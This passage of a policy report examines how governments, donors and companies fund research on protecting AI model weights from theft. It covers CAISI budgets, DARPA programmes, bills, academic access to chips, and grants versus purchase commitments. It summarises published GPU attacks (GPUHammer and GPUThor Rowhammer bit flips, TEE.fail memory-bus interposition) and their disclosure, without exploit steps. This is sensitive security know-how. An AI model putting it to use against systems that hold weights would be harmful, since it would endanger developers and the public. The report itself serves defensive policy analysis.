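A university could use AI Forge to study few of the weight-security topics in the earlier sections, because a proposal has to address one of the 15 challenges. The terms of the first round also suit software better than hardware. It offered computing through the cloud, and applicants couldn't put computing hardware in their main budget, but a team that measures a chip's radio emissions needs physical access to the chip. Twelve months is also short compared with the 18 months to four years that leading firms estimate for making a secure weight module tamper-resistant.

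Some weight-security projects would suit the DARPA programme if its list of challenges allowed them. A team could build and attack a small verified gateway for model outputs within a year, or test ways of checking a model's answers for hidden data. The programme prefers permissive open-source licences, which suit tools that every developer should be able to use. DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months, so it could add weight security at the next revision without a new law, most naturally under adversarial robustness.

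### CAISI's budget

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus to national security and foreign AI. It evaluates models for dangerous abilities and develops standards for doing so. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, puts its funding at about $15 million a year, because the centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years.

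Almost everyone who has looked at CAISI's budget thinks it is too low, but they disagree about how much CAISI needs. The administration has requested $28 million for 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), though the Institute for Progress gives the figure as $27 million. The institute estimates that a "limited" CAISI would need $26 million, and that one able to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan would need $84 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own secure computing facilities.

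| Proposal or budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| Appropriation plus loan | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363, a bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped version | $84 million |
| Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | About $100 million |
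| Federation of American Scientists, CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

The Institute for Progress writes that the limited version of CAISI it costed would lack the capacity "to proactively protect AI IP from security threats". Model weights are a large part of that IP. The administration's request is only slightly larger than the cost of the limited version, so on this estimate CAISI could get nearly triple its current appropriation and still be unable to do that work.

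Even the $84 million version would not be much of a research funder. Its four main lines of work come to $52 million:

- bringing AI experts into government ($3.5 million)
- developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million)
- monitoring AI and running the evaluations ($13.7 million)
- sharing results and working with industry ($10.2 million)

Most of the remaining $32 million goes on leadership, support staff, overhead and computing. The Institute for Progress sets contracts and grants at 10 per cent of the cost of staff and overhead. That is about $7 million a year for all of CAISI's subjects, which is not enough to fund five AI Forge projects at the first-round cap. CAISI could write a test for how well an accelerator hides its radio emissions, but another funder would have to pay for a better accelerator.

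The secure facilities in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal are more directly relevant, because a government centre that holds developers' most capable models for testing would be a target and would need the kind of building that RAND and the SL5 drafters describe. Building one would give the government experience that private operators could use. But the centre's purpose would still be to evaluate models, and nobody has said how much of the set-up cost would go towards new security technology.

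All these estimates are judgements about how many people a set of tasks requires. The Institute for Progress spoke to organisations that evaluate AI and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. It adds that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave this work the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That comparison is a poor guide to need, since testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a larger budget. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise his bill's figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because, as FedScoop reports, he thought nobody could know exactly what CAISI would need.

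More money for CAISI may also mean less for other work at NIST. In the figures Gates and Szakal present, CAISI gains $17 million in 2027, while funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole falls from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST says it would protect its investments in AI and cybersecurity. If Congress doesn't act, the Institute for Progress suggests shifting funds to CAISI from elsewhere in NIST, such as the Information Technology Laboratory's AI work. That laboratory also writes NIST's cybersecurity guidelines, so a careless transfer could harm weight security.

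The 2027 figures are not final. The House's version of the spending bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wants. Congress had not passed any regular spending bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. If the same terms apply to NIST, CAISI still has roughly last year's budget.

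### Large sums for other kinds of AI research

The Genesis Mission is a government-wide effort, announced in November 2025, to speed up scientific discovery with AI. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy announced 278 awards that will share up to $5 billion, or up to $18 million each on average. Skinner (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of them, the department's national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four.

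NSF also announced $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories that researchers can program remotely, and $83 million for data centres and services for science. The defence department expects to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027. Its main project is a computing environment for biosecurity, and Skinner says its funding will grow from $30 million to $150 million a year.

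Genesis supports research that uses AI, and there is little in the announcements about protecting AI from theft, so even the label "other" overstates its relevance. It is still a useful measure of scale, because 1 per cent of the Energy Department's $5 billion would be $50 million, five times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. The national laboratories have long experience of guarding secrets, so the department would be a plausible home for some of the missing research, though it has not announced any so far.

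Alarm about AI security can end up supporting this kind of spending. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* asks for $1.2 billion for the Genesis mission in 2027 and at least $3 billion a year after that, to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities and datasets. Its author is president of the University of Arizona and chairs a Genesis subcommittee at the Energy Department. The plan may have merit, but it isn't a response to a security failure, and universities like the author's stand to receive some of the money.

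A new programme for weight security would also have to compete for a shrinking budget. The White House's chief science adviser said in July that total federal research funding will fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Two smaller examples have "AI" and "security" in their descriptions but don't fund work on securing weights. NIST is putting $20 million into two centres run with MITRE, one meant to make American manufacturers more productive with AI and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The second could reduce the damage from a stolen model, but it won't make the model harder to steal. NSF has granted $1.18 million in Indiana for AI security research that isn't about the theft of weights. Anyone who adds up the results of a grant database search for "AI security" will count projects like these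 and get a total that is much too high.

Counting export-control funding can also inflate the figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, $414.2 million to protect advanced technologies from foreign adversaries, about 40 times CAISI's appropriation. The money is mainly for licensing and enforcement, however, and export licensing doesn't prevent a state from stealing weights.

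### What American bills ask for

Congress sets up a programme and permits spending on it through an authorisation act, then supplies the money through an appropriations act. None of the measures below would by itself pay for research on protecting weights.

Section 321 of the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 calls for a report on the security of model weights. A good report could settle some recurring questions in this research, such as which agencies already fund relevant work and which secret technology they could release. It would cost little and could come before a decision on larger sums. But the section calls only for a report, and the bill was still a draft.

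H.R. 9363 is further along. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, as part of a package of AI bills. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as putting CAISI into law and authorising its funding. A permanent legal basis would make the centre harder for a later administration to close, and so safer for work that takes years. The bill's $20 million a year is less than the figure for even the limited CAISI.

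The annual defence authorisation acts mostly affect what the military buys and how it protects its own systems. Under section 1513 of the act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, the defence department must develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, covering risks that include theft. Suppliers may spend more on protection as a result, but they would do so to win contracts, not because they received a research grant.

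The 2027 act is unfinished, but the House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House version would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. That could help funders choose between projects by producing better evidence about attacks on military AI systems. The programme wouldn't require a private developer to report the theft of a model that the department doesn't use.

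A Senate vote to begin debating the bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July. Democrats opposed it over military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending, so the delay is not evidence of how senators view the AI provisions. Three months later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Both chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it.

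Some of the competing provisions may be relevant to altered hardware. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists bans on certain sources of supply and supply chain risk frameworks among the reforms that lawmakers are pursuing. Rules about where the military buys its parts could give trusted suppliers more business, but they don't replace research on how to inspect those parts.

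### Britain and the European Union

The British government has issued a call for information on secure AI infrastructure, asking companies and researchers what they can do and what they would need. The call doesn't fund any of the work, but it is a sensible first step when the buyer doesn't know the state of the technology. Like the American request for a report on weight security, it shows interest but so far has no published research budget behind it.

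The programmes Britain funds have aims other than securing weights. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. It supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend, which doesn't necessarily make their weights harder to steal.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund high-risk research, gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. The programme aimed to combine AI with mathematical proofs to provide guarantees about what a system will do. This work is more closely connected to weights, because better tools for writing and checking proofs would also help engineers verify the software that controls what leaves a data centre. Tools that repair proofs automatically would be especially useful to companies that update their code every day, but that benefit would be a by-product of the programme.

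The European Commission offered about €9 million in 2025 for contractors to help its AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models. The European Union does more about weight security through regulation than through funding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies pay for this themselves. The requirement gives them a reason to buy better protection once it exists, but the word "adequate" is unlikely to cover protection that no supplier can yet provide.

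### Gifts and donations

Philanthropy has paid for much of the thinking about weight security. RAND funded its work on the subject, including the security levels, with gifts from supporters and income from its operations.

This kind of work is cheap compared with engineering because it needs little more than researchers and access to experts, while designing a new accelerator takes a large team of specialists and time at a chip factory. Donors can pay people to identify what is missing, and perhaps fund a small prototype or an attack on an existing chip, but few could afford to develop the finished device.

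Private donors have some advantages over an agency. They can act within weeks, fund work that embarrasses a government supplier, and pay for the first measurements, so that a public programme doesn't have to begin by finding out whether the problem is real. But a field with few donors depends on their continued interest, and hardware research takes longer than many grants last.

The EPIC Act, a bill, would create a foundation to support NIST with contributions from industry and philanthropies, which could fund work such as fellowships and partnerships with companies. The Institute for Progress favours the idea but thinks CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. There would be a conflict of interest if an AI developer helped pay for the centre that tests its models or sets the standard for its security. Companies could more easily support a shared test laboratory for side channels,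 since none of them would be paying for an evaluation of its own product.

### What companies and investors pay

Companies almost certainly spend more on relevant research than governments and donors do, but they don't publish how much. Chipmakers fund work on confidential computing as part of developing their products. AI developers' security teams do some research, but the companies' accounts don't separate its cost from that of guards, software licences and routine maintenance.

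By a rough calculation, this spending could easily exceed the public figures. If American firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, as CNAS reports, 0.1 per cent of that would be $109 million, more than the fully equipped CAISI would cost in a year. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the real share is higher or lower, or how much of the spending goes on problems that existing products can't solve.

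Venture capital is easier to see. Irregular, which sells security assessments and tests how models behave in cyberattacks, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Its work can reveal weaknesses in the systems that hold weights, so the table labels the investment as useful. The $80 million funds the whole business, including sales and future growth, and the share that pays for research is unknown.

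Venture investors want products with many buyers and a quick route to revenue. Security testing and monitoring software fit, but a secure weight module has perhaps a dozen potential customers and is years from production. Even a secure version of an ordinary server component is hard to finance if the customer's current supplier can add a similar feature later. Sensible investment decisions can therefore leave the hardware problems in the draft SL5 standard unfunded.

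Developers could publish how much they spend each year on research into weight security, split between defences against criminals and defences against states. This would carry little risk because it wouldn't tell an attacker how any of the defences work. A government deciding whether to fund the same research would then have some idea of what its money would add.

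## What stops universities from doing more of this work?

Universities could do much of the research that companies have little reason to fund, especially research on how to attack the products those companies sell. Universities have limited funding for this work, but lack of access to information is often a bigger obstacle, because chipmakers keep their designs secret and governments classify much of what they know about attackers.

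### Studying a chip without its plans

A series of attacks from the University of Toronto illustrates the difficulty. They use Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of memory cells repeatedly until charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers had used it against ordinary processors for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first such flips in a GPU's memory. The layout of that memory and its built-in defences are trade secrets, so the team had to infer both from the chip's behaviour.

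Researchers can inspect the connection between the processor and its memory on an ordinary server, but they can't easily do this on a GPU because GPU makers solder the memory to the board. In the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, Saileshwar compares the work to "hammering blind". The team could see nothing until a bit flipped, and they nearly gave up before that happened.

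Working this way also led researchers to underestimate the danger. Memory regularly refreshes the charge in its cells, and earlier teams assumed that the built-in defence could act at every refresh. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that it acts only about once in 72 refreshes. Exploiting this and another undocumented behaviour raised the number of bit flips on the same type of card from 16 to about 114,000 per gigabyte.

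NVIDIA had recommended error correction as a defense against the earlier attacks. It repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two. When it detects two, the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to shut down, and the attacker's program can still use the corrupted data until then. The team used this delay to take control of a computer with error correction switched on. With better documentation, outsiders might have found the weakness before customers came to rely on error correction.

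Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University had similar trouble with confidential computing. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they intercepted messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU and compared them with the company's patents. NVIDIA had named one security processor as performing attestation in a talk and a different one in its patents. The researchers also tried to read about four million control registers from outside the protected area; 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains them all. They could not assess the data path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's standard programming software, because important parts of CUDA are closed.

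A clear public specification from NVIDIA would also settle the dispute over whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees with Asad and Grunseid on this question.

Closed chip designs hold back defensive research even more than attack research, because outsiders can attack a finished chip but can't change it. Graviton, a 2018 proposal for confidential computing on GPUs, required changes to the part of the chip that processes commands, so its designers could only test it by emulation.

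### Getting hold of current machines

The GPUThor team tested four types of graphics card but had to rent three of them from a cloud provider that gave no option to switch on error correction. The most vulnerable card was one of those three, so the team could only estimate that its attack would cause an uncorrectable error on that card every 20 minutes. On the A6000, the team measured one an hour. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports successful takeovers of all four cards with error correction on, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000.

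A laboratory can buy a workstation card for a few thousand dollars, but data centre accelerators cost far more, and the newest may not be available in the configuration researchers need. In September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, no cloud provider offered NVIDIA's B100 with confidential computing enabled, so the researchers couldn't measure the overhead of its protections. Asad and Grunseid published results for the related B200 eleven months later.

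Grants make the delay worse. Suppose a team applies for a three-year grant, waits nine months for a decision and studies the best chip available when it applied. If a new generation comes out every two years, the chip will be nearly two generations old when the grant ends. The IBM and Ohio State study covers the H100, but driver code suggested that NVIDIA had already moved some start-up tasks to a different security processor in the next generation. It would help if grants let researchers replace their hardware halfway through or funded a general method of testing chips.

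Some security questions can only be studied on a large cluster. IAPS describes frontier clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. A university with 500 chips would have 0.25 per cent as many as a 200,000-chip cluster. That is plenty for testing attacks on a single server, but not for learning whether monitoring tools can keep up with a whole cluster's traffic or whether thousands of neighbouring chips mask one chip's radio emissions.

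Access to models is also a problem for AI security research in general. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 experts on 105 areas of reliability and security research, and IAPS's summary, *Expert Survey*, says that limited access to models impedes research. It recommends continued support for the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing time and other resources, and asks companies to waive some access fees. Limited access should matter less for weight security, because a team can practise stealing an open-weight model. Cloud computing time is also of little use for research that requires physically opening the server.

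### What governments keep secret

A university can measure how strongly a server radiates, but it can't easily find out how weak a signal the best intelligence agencies can read. Without that figure, it can't tell whether a shield that makes the signal a thousand times weaker is good enough.

Governments also keep some defences secret, such as the anti-tamper technology that Nevo wants US agencies to license or release. Releasing it is risky, because the same techniques may protect weapons, and an adversary who understood them could look for ways around them. But while the techniques stay secret, a university may spend years reinventing something that a defence laboratory already has.

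Proposals for sharing secret information are mostly aimed at companies. IAPS wants governments to give companies declassified threat intelligence, and Nevo wants faster security clearances for key industry staff. Nevo's plan for sharing intelligence also mentions "high-priority third parties", which could include universities. Clearances would help only some academics, since the United States normally grants them only to citizens and many of its graduate students in computing come from abroad.

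For most university work, a declassified summary of the threat would be more useful than a security clearance. It could specify, for example, that a defence should withstand an attacker who has a given budget and can place a sensor ten metres away. Researchers could then test defences against that requirement and publish the results without learning how any agency operates.

### When researchers publish an attack

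Publishing an attack tells customers about a weakness and gives the vendor a reason to fix it, but it also teaches attackers. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report the flaw privately and agree to wait before publishing. The GPUThor case went like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2026 | The researchers report the attack to NVIDIA, which asks them to keep it secret until 25 August |
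| 21 August | NVIDIA publishes a security notice |
| 25 August | The researchers publish their paper |
| 15 November | The researchers plan to release their attack code |

The researchers also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division about the flaw. The 118 days between the first report and the paper might have been enough to write and distribute a fix for a software flaw, but the researchers say a complete fix for this flaw requires new hardware. NVIDIA could therefore only advise customers to combine error correction with a feature that limits which memory a device can reach, to watch for errors, and to restrict untrusted programs.

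Even advice can fail to reach the people who need it. OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for scientists, circulated NVIDIA's guidance and pointed out that the attack has no CVE number. Many security tools rely on CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so an operator who depends on such a tool may never see a warning.

A vendor can also take part in disclosure and change nothing, as happened with the TEE.fail attack. On 28 October 2025, AMD published *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* and Intel published a notice. Both companies thanked the researchers by name but ruled the attack out of scope.

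The argument for publishing is weaker when nobody can repair the hardware, because attackers can use the information for as long as the chips stay in service, which can be a long time. North Carolina State University researchers announced a flaw in AI accelerators that can expose information about training data (*Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, 2025). A reliable fix could be years away, according to ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data*.

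As a general rule, keeping flaws secret would still protect weights less well than publishing them. OC5 attackers have the staff to find such flaws themselves, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from weaker attackers and from customers. A customer who knows about GPUThor can refuse to share a GPU with strangers, even without a patch. Delaying the release of the attack code, as the Toronto team is doing, gives customers time to react and makes the attack harder for less skilled criminals to copy.

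A ban on publication would also take away academics' main reward for finding flaws, since publications lead to jobs and grants. The Toronto group reported an earlier attack, GPUBreach, to NVIDIA and three cloud companies in November 2025. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* says that Google paid the researchers $600. A funder that restricts publication would have to offer another reward.

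### Ways to give academics access

Some forms of access already exist, but the one designed most directly for this research is still a proposal.

| Form of access | Does it exist? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Public testbed for attacks on AI hardware | Proposed by Nevo | None so far |
| Open designs | In part: NVIDIA publishes its kernel driver and some attestation tools | The IBM and Ohio State team used the driver to trace how data move |
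| Agreements with chipmakers | Yes, case by case | Google's reviews of AMD's and Intel's confidential computing |
| Joint projects and placements in companies | Yes, case by case | The IBM and Ohio State study, and GUARDAIN, the design for Huawei's accelerator |
| Cleared university centres | Yes, for defence research | Any work on protecting weights is not public |

Nevo suggests that either CAISI or CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintain testbeds for penetration testing, side-channel analysis and intrusion attempts on AI hardware. Visiting teams could change settings that a cloud provider locks, attach probes and sometimes destroy a chip. The testbed's operator should buy each new generation of hardware as soon as it goes on sale. A single university would struggle to justify buying an expensive server for destructive tests, but even one current server would help many teams if they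 took turns.

Even with a testbed, secret chip designs would still hold researchers back unless chipmakers also supplied documentation. Chipmakers could share it under confidentiality agreements, but much of the benefit would be lost if they could veto publication. It would be better to let researchers publish after a fixed period, extended only if the chipmaker needs time to fix a specific flaw. The government could make cooperation a condition of buying a company's chips, although the effect would depend on how much the company needs the sale.

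Open hardware would let researchers change a design as well as attack it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that researchers have generally had more freedom to customise AI accelerators other than GPUs. An open accelerator would be far slower than NVIDIA's best, but good enough for testing a new tamper sensor or a check on commands. A chipmaker would still have to adapt the result to its own products.

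Placements give access to things a testbed cannot include, such as a live service with real customers. DARPA says AI Forge will offer universities frontier-scale computing and models, as well as an exchange of talent with companies and government. Security-cleared centres, such as Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, could test defences against classified attack methods, but they are a poor fit for students who need to publish.

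The US National Science Foundation has an opportunity to put these ideas on its agenda. It asked the National Academies to hold a meeting in April 2026 on research priorities for securing AI systems. An issue paper on priorities and gaps will follow, according to *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026).

### Training people

Academic projects also train specialists. The GPUHammer team consisted of an assistant professor, a second-year doctoral student and a fourth-year undergraduate, and both students went on to work on GPUThor. IAPS's summary of the expert survey identifies the shortage of specialised talent as a separate problem and recommends funding training.

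Training a researcher takes longer than most grants last. An American doctorate takes about five or six years, so students who start in 2027 will mostly finish in 2032 or later, well after the SL5 drafters want developers to be able to reach that level. Students can still do useful research before they graduate. But a project of up to a year, as in AI Forge, covers only a small part of a doctorate, and a professor can't responsibly take on a student without any idea who will pay for the rest. Fellowships tied to students would solve this better than more short projects.

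### Does academic work matter if a few companies decide?

A few companies decide how to protect frontier weights, so academic research matters only if they or their suppliers act on it. NVIDIA issued security notices after the Toronto group's findings, but AMD and Intel changed nothing after TEE.fail. No frontier developer has publicly said that it redesigned how it protects weights because of an attack demonstrated by university researchers.

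The evidence that academics find weaknesses is better. No survey appears to give their share of all known TEE flaws, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites 12 works on flaws in the AMD and Intel technology that NVIDIA's protection depends on. Two are reviews by Google, and academic researchers led nearly all the others. This count exaggerates the academic share of discoveries, because academics need to publish, while companies can fix flaws they find in their own products without publishing them. Still, it suggests that without universities, customers would know much less about the products they buy.

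Researchers outside NVIDIA were also working on GPU defences several years before the company introduced confidential computing on its GPUs. Microsoft researchers led the work on Graviton, and the Korean university KAIST led a related project, HIX, in 2019. This timing doesn't prove that NVIDIA used their ideas.

The Toronto attacks are less relevant to frontier weights than the headlines suggest. They worked on workstation cards, whereas large AI data centres mostly use accelerators with a different type of memory, HBM. According to The Next Web, neither NVIDIA nor the researchers saw bit flips on those accelerators. The attacker must also run a program on the victim's GPU, which is harder at a company that doesn't share its machines. Better access to the chips that hold frontier models would have let the team spend more of its effort on them.

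Some ways of protecting model weights don't need universities. For example, the secure inference centres that RAND proposes mostly need engineers and builders if existing technology suffices. Universities have more to offer where the problem is still scientific. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* gives wider use of confidential computing as one priority that needs deep technical research. Although a university can't manufacture a competitive accelerator, it can test whether one protects the data it processes and publish the results even if the manufacturer objects.

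## Which incentives would bring chip and software firms to build protections sooner?

University research protects model weights only once a company builds the result into a product. A grant can speed up a chip prototype, but a feature that misses the deadline for one generation of chips has to wait for the next. A buyer who commits early can therefore save more time than a larger grant that comes late. Software firms have no such deadline, and their main obstacle is a lack of shared tools, which every company needs but none wants to build alone.

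### From prototype to data centre

A new chip security feature goes through six stages, and incentives can shorten only some of the delays.

| Stage | What happens | What can shorten it | What it can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Engineers show that the feature works, and others attack it | Grants, testbeds, access to government technology | Failed experiments |
| Specification freeze | The chipmaker fixes the list of features for its next chip | A purchase commitment or standard that comes before the freeze | The wait for the next generation after a missed freeze |
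| Design | Engineers fit the feature into the chip and check the whole design | Money for more engineers and better tools | Checks that need a finished design |
| Fabrication | A factory makes test chips, then production chips | Factory capacity reserved in advance | Manufacturing time, and a repeat if the test chips are faulty |
| Certification | Independent testers examine the product | Requirements written early, more testers | Time to attack real hardware |
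| Deployment | Data centres install the chips and adapt their software | Procurement rules, ready-made software | Older chips that operators keep using |

No chipmaker appears to have published how long each stage takes for a security feature. The most specific public estimate is from Gekker and colleagues, who give 18 months to four years for tamper resistance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, estimates that leading firms would need the same amount of time, but the firms have not promised to meet that schedule. The range describes technical effort, so waiting for a specification freeze or a factory could take additional time.

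CNAS studied chips that could enforce export rules, for example by running only with a valid licence. Such chips need many of the same protections as chips that secure model weights, because in both cases the attacker may have physical access to the chip.

Estimates for a whole AI company are longer. Gekker and colleagues think developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. A programme that began in January 2027 would reach SL5 in 2032 at the earliest, well after the SL5 drafters' target of 2028 or 2029.

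Nevo, a senior author of the same paper, had earlier proposed a national sprint of two to three years with a narrower goal. He wanted the tools for SL5 to be available, even if companies didn't use all of them straight away. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that even developing this option could take years, because it is hard to protect a model that many untrusted people are using.

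Funding faster work brings a feature forward only if the prototype is then ready for an earlier specification freeze. Suppose a chipmaker freezes a new specification every 24 months, the next freeze is 12 months away, and a prototype needs 18 months. The feature will miss that freeze and have to wait for the next one, at month 36. A grant that cuts the work to 12 months brings the feature forward by two years, but if the grant only cuts it to 14 months, the feature still has to wait until month 36. A funder should therefore find out the freeze date before paying for speed. The chipmaker would probably require a confidentiality agreement to share it.

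Some protection can arrive earlier if chipmakers introduce it in steps. CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates for existing chips, then making chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open them leaves a permanent mark, and finally making them fully tamper-proof.

The early steps would do less to protect weights than to enforce export rules. Firmware can't fix the weakness in memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits. Tamper evidence can't recover stolen weights, but it would be useful on delivery because an operator could reject a suspicious chip before loading any weights onto it.

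### Paying for the work in advance

A hypothetical project helps to compare the ways of paying. The figures here and in the variations below are illustrative. Suppose a feature costs $300 million to develop and has a 60 per cent chance of working. If it works, the chipmaker's future sales from it are worth $300 million today (their present value). The expected earnings are $180 million, $120 million less than the cost, so the chipmaker won't start.

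The government could close this gap with push funding, which supports the work before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

| Push instrument | Who bears the risk of failure | What triggers payment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly the government | An approved proposal, then spending | The team produces a paper that no company uses |
| DARPA-style programme | Mostly the government | Progress at agreed milestones | The programme ends before a chipmaker adopts the result |
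| Other Transaction agreement | Both sides, as they negotiate | Milestones or a working prototype | Loose terms leave the public with few rights to the result |
| SBIR or STTR award | The government, up to the size of the award | Work in each phase | The small company runs out of money before it finds a buyer |
| Tax credit | Both, in proportion to the credit | Eligible spending | Companies relabel ordinary work as security research |
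| Licence for government anti-tamper technology | The government risks its secrets, the company its development money | No payment; the company gets access when it signs | Agencies refuse, or the technique doesn't suit a fast chip |

A grant of $120 million would close the gap immediately. A tax credit would have to cover 40 per cent of the development cost to match it, and a more typical credit of 20 per cent would leave the project $60 million short. The credit would also go to companies that would have done the work anyway, so it is a poor tool for a problem that concerns a handful of chipmakers.

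A cheap, early test could reduce the gap more than either. Suppose the first $50 million pays for a prototype that shows for certain whether the feature will work, and the chipmaker spends the remaining $250 million only if it does. The chipmaker's expected cost falls from $300 million to $200 million, and the gap falls from $120 million to $20 million. Real prototypes are less conclusive, but the potential savings are a good reason to fund testbeds and independent attacks before paying for a whole chip.

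The government could close the gap without cash by releasing secret technology. If access to a government technique saved $60 million and raised the chance of success to 80 per cent, the project's expected earnings would equal its cost, at $240 million. Nevo has called for such releases and also suggests using SBIR and STTR awards to make anti-tamper and emission-control technology cheaper to build into ordinary hardware. SBIR awards support research by small companies, and STTR awards require such a company to work with a university or another non-profit research institution.

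Small companies can build sensors, protective enclosures and test equipment, but very large companies make the main accelerators. CNAS expects the firms that build and sell AI chips to do the large majority of the necessary research themselves, but says an academic or commercial laboratory could, for example, develop a tamper-proof enclosure for chipmakers to adopt later.

DARPA-style programmes are good at abandoning weak ideas because a programme manager can stop one project and move its money to another. Nevo wants DARPA and NSF to take hardware security technology to at least TRL 5, meaning it works in a setting similar to the real one. Data centre operators want to buy technology that is much more mature than that, so a company would still have to finish developing it.

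Other Transaction agreements could help bring in a chipmaker that would refuse a standard contract. They fall outside most US government purchasing rules, so an agency can negotiate over patents, accounting and cost sharing. IAPS lists them among the ways to fund research on data centre security. A later report, CNAS (2024), names NIST, DARPA projects and the defence department's Microelectronics Commons among possible funders and coordinators. Any of them would do best to involve a chipmaker before the specification freeze.

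### Paying only for results

Pull funding pays for a result. In a purchase commitment, for example, the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or to pay extra for each unit that other customers buy. CNAS describes such promises as binding contracts that guarantee a market, and credits them with encouraging new vaccines.

Suppose the government in the example promises to pay in year 3. The chipmaker discounts future money at 10 per cent a year and has a 60 per cent chance of receiving the payment. To be worth $120 million today, the promise *P* must satisfy

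0.6 × *P*/1.1³ = $120 million

The promise is therefore about $266 million, or $2,662 for each of 100,000 accelerators. The government can borrow more cheaply, so it might discount at 3 per cent. The promise's expected cost today would then be 0.6 × $266 million/1.03³, or about $146 million.

| | Grant | Purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $120 million | $266 million |
| When the government pays | Now | Year 3 |
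| Payment if the feature fails | $120 million | Nothing |
| Expected cost to the government today | $120 million | About $146 million |

The commitment's expected cost is $26 million higher because the chipmaker has to finance the work while it waits, but the public loses nothing if the project fails. The chipmaker also has a reason to finish the product, whereas a company with a grant can lose interest halfway and still meet its obligations.

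A commitment is worth less to a company that can't easily borrow. For a start-up with a discount rate of 25 per cent, the government in the example would have to promise about $391 million, at an expected cost of $215 million. Grants therefore suit start-ups and universities better, while commitments suit large chipmakers.

Companies must also believe that they will be paid. If the chipmaker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a later Congress will refuse to pay, the promised payment has to rise from $266 million to $333 million. Setting the money aside at the start would avoid most of that increase. A delay also reduces the payment's value. If the feature missed a generation and reached the market in year 5, the original promise would be worth only $99 million, and the project would again lose money.

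The contract needs a minimum and a maximum number of units. At $2,662 per accelerator, sales of 50,000 would bring in only half of what the chipmaker needs. Without a maximum, sales of 500,000 would cost the government about $1.3 billion. The contract also has to define the feature before the chipmaker freezes its specification, and specify who will test the result.

### Prizes, procurement and rules

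A government can also reward results without promising to buy a particular product.

| Pull instrument | Who bears the risk of failure | What triggers payment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Competitors | Winning under published rules | The winner never turns the entry into a product |
| Purchase commitment | The supplier, until it succeeds | Delivery or sale of units that pass the test | Companies don't trust the promise |
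| Procurement tied to a verified level | The supplier | An ordinary sale | Officials grant exceptions because nobody qualifies |
| Standard | Companies that invest early | No public payment; buyers favour products that comply | The standard demands only what companies already do |
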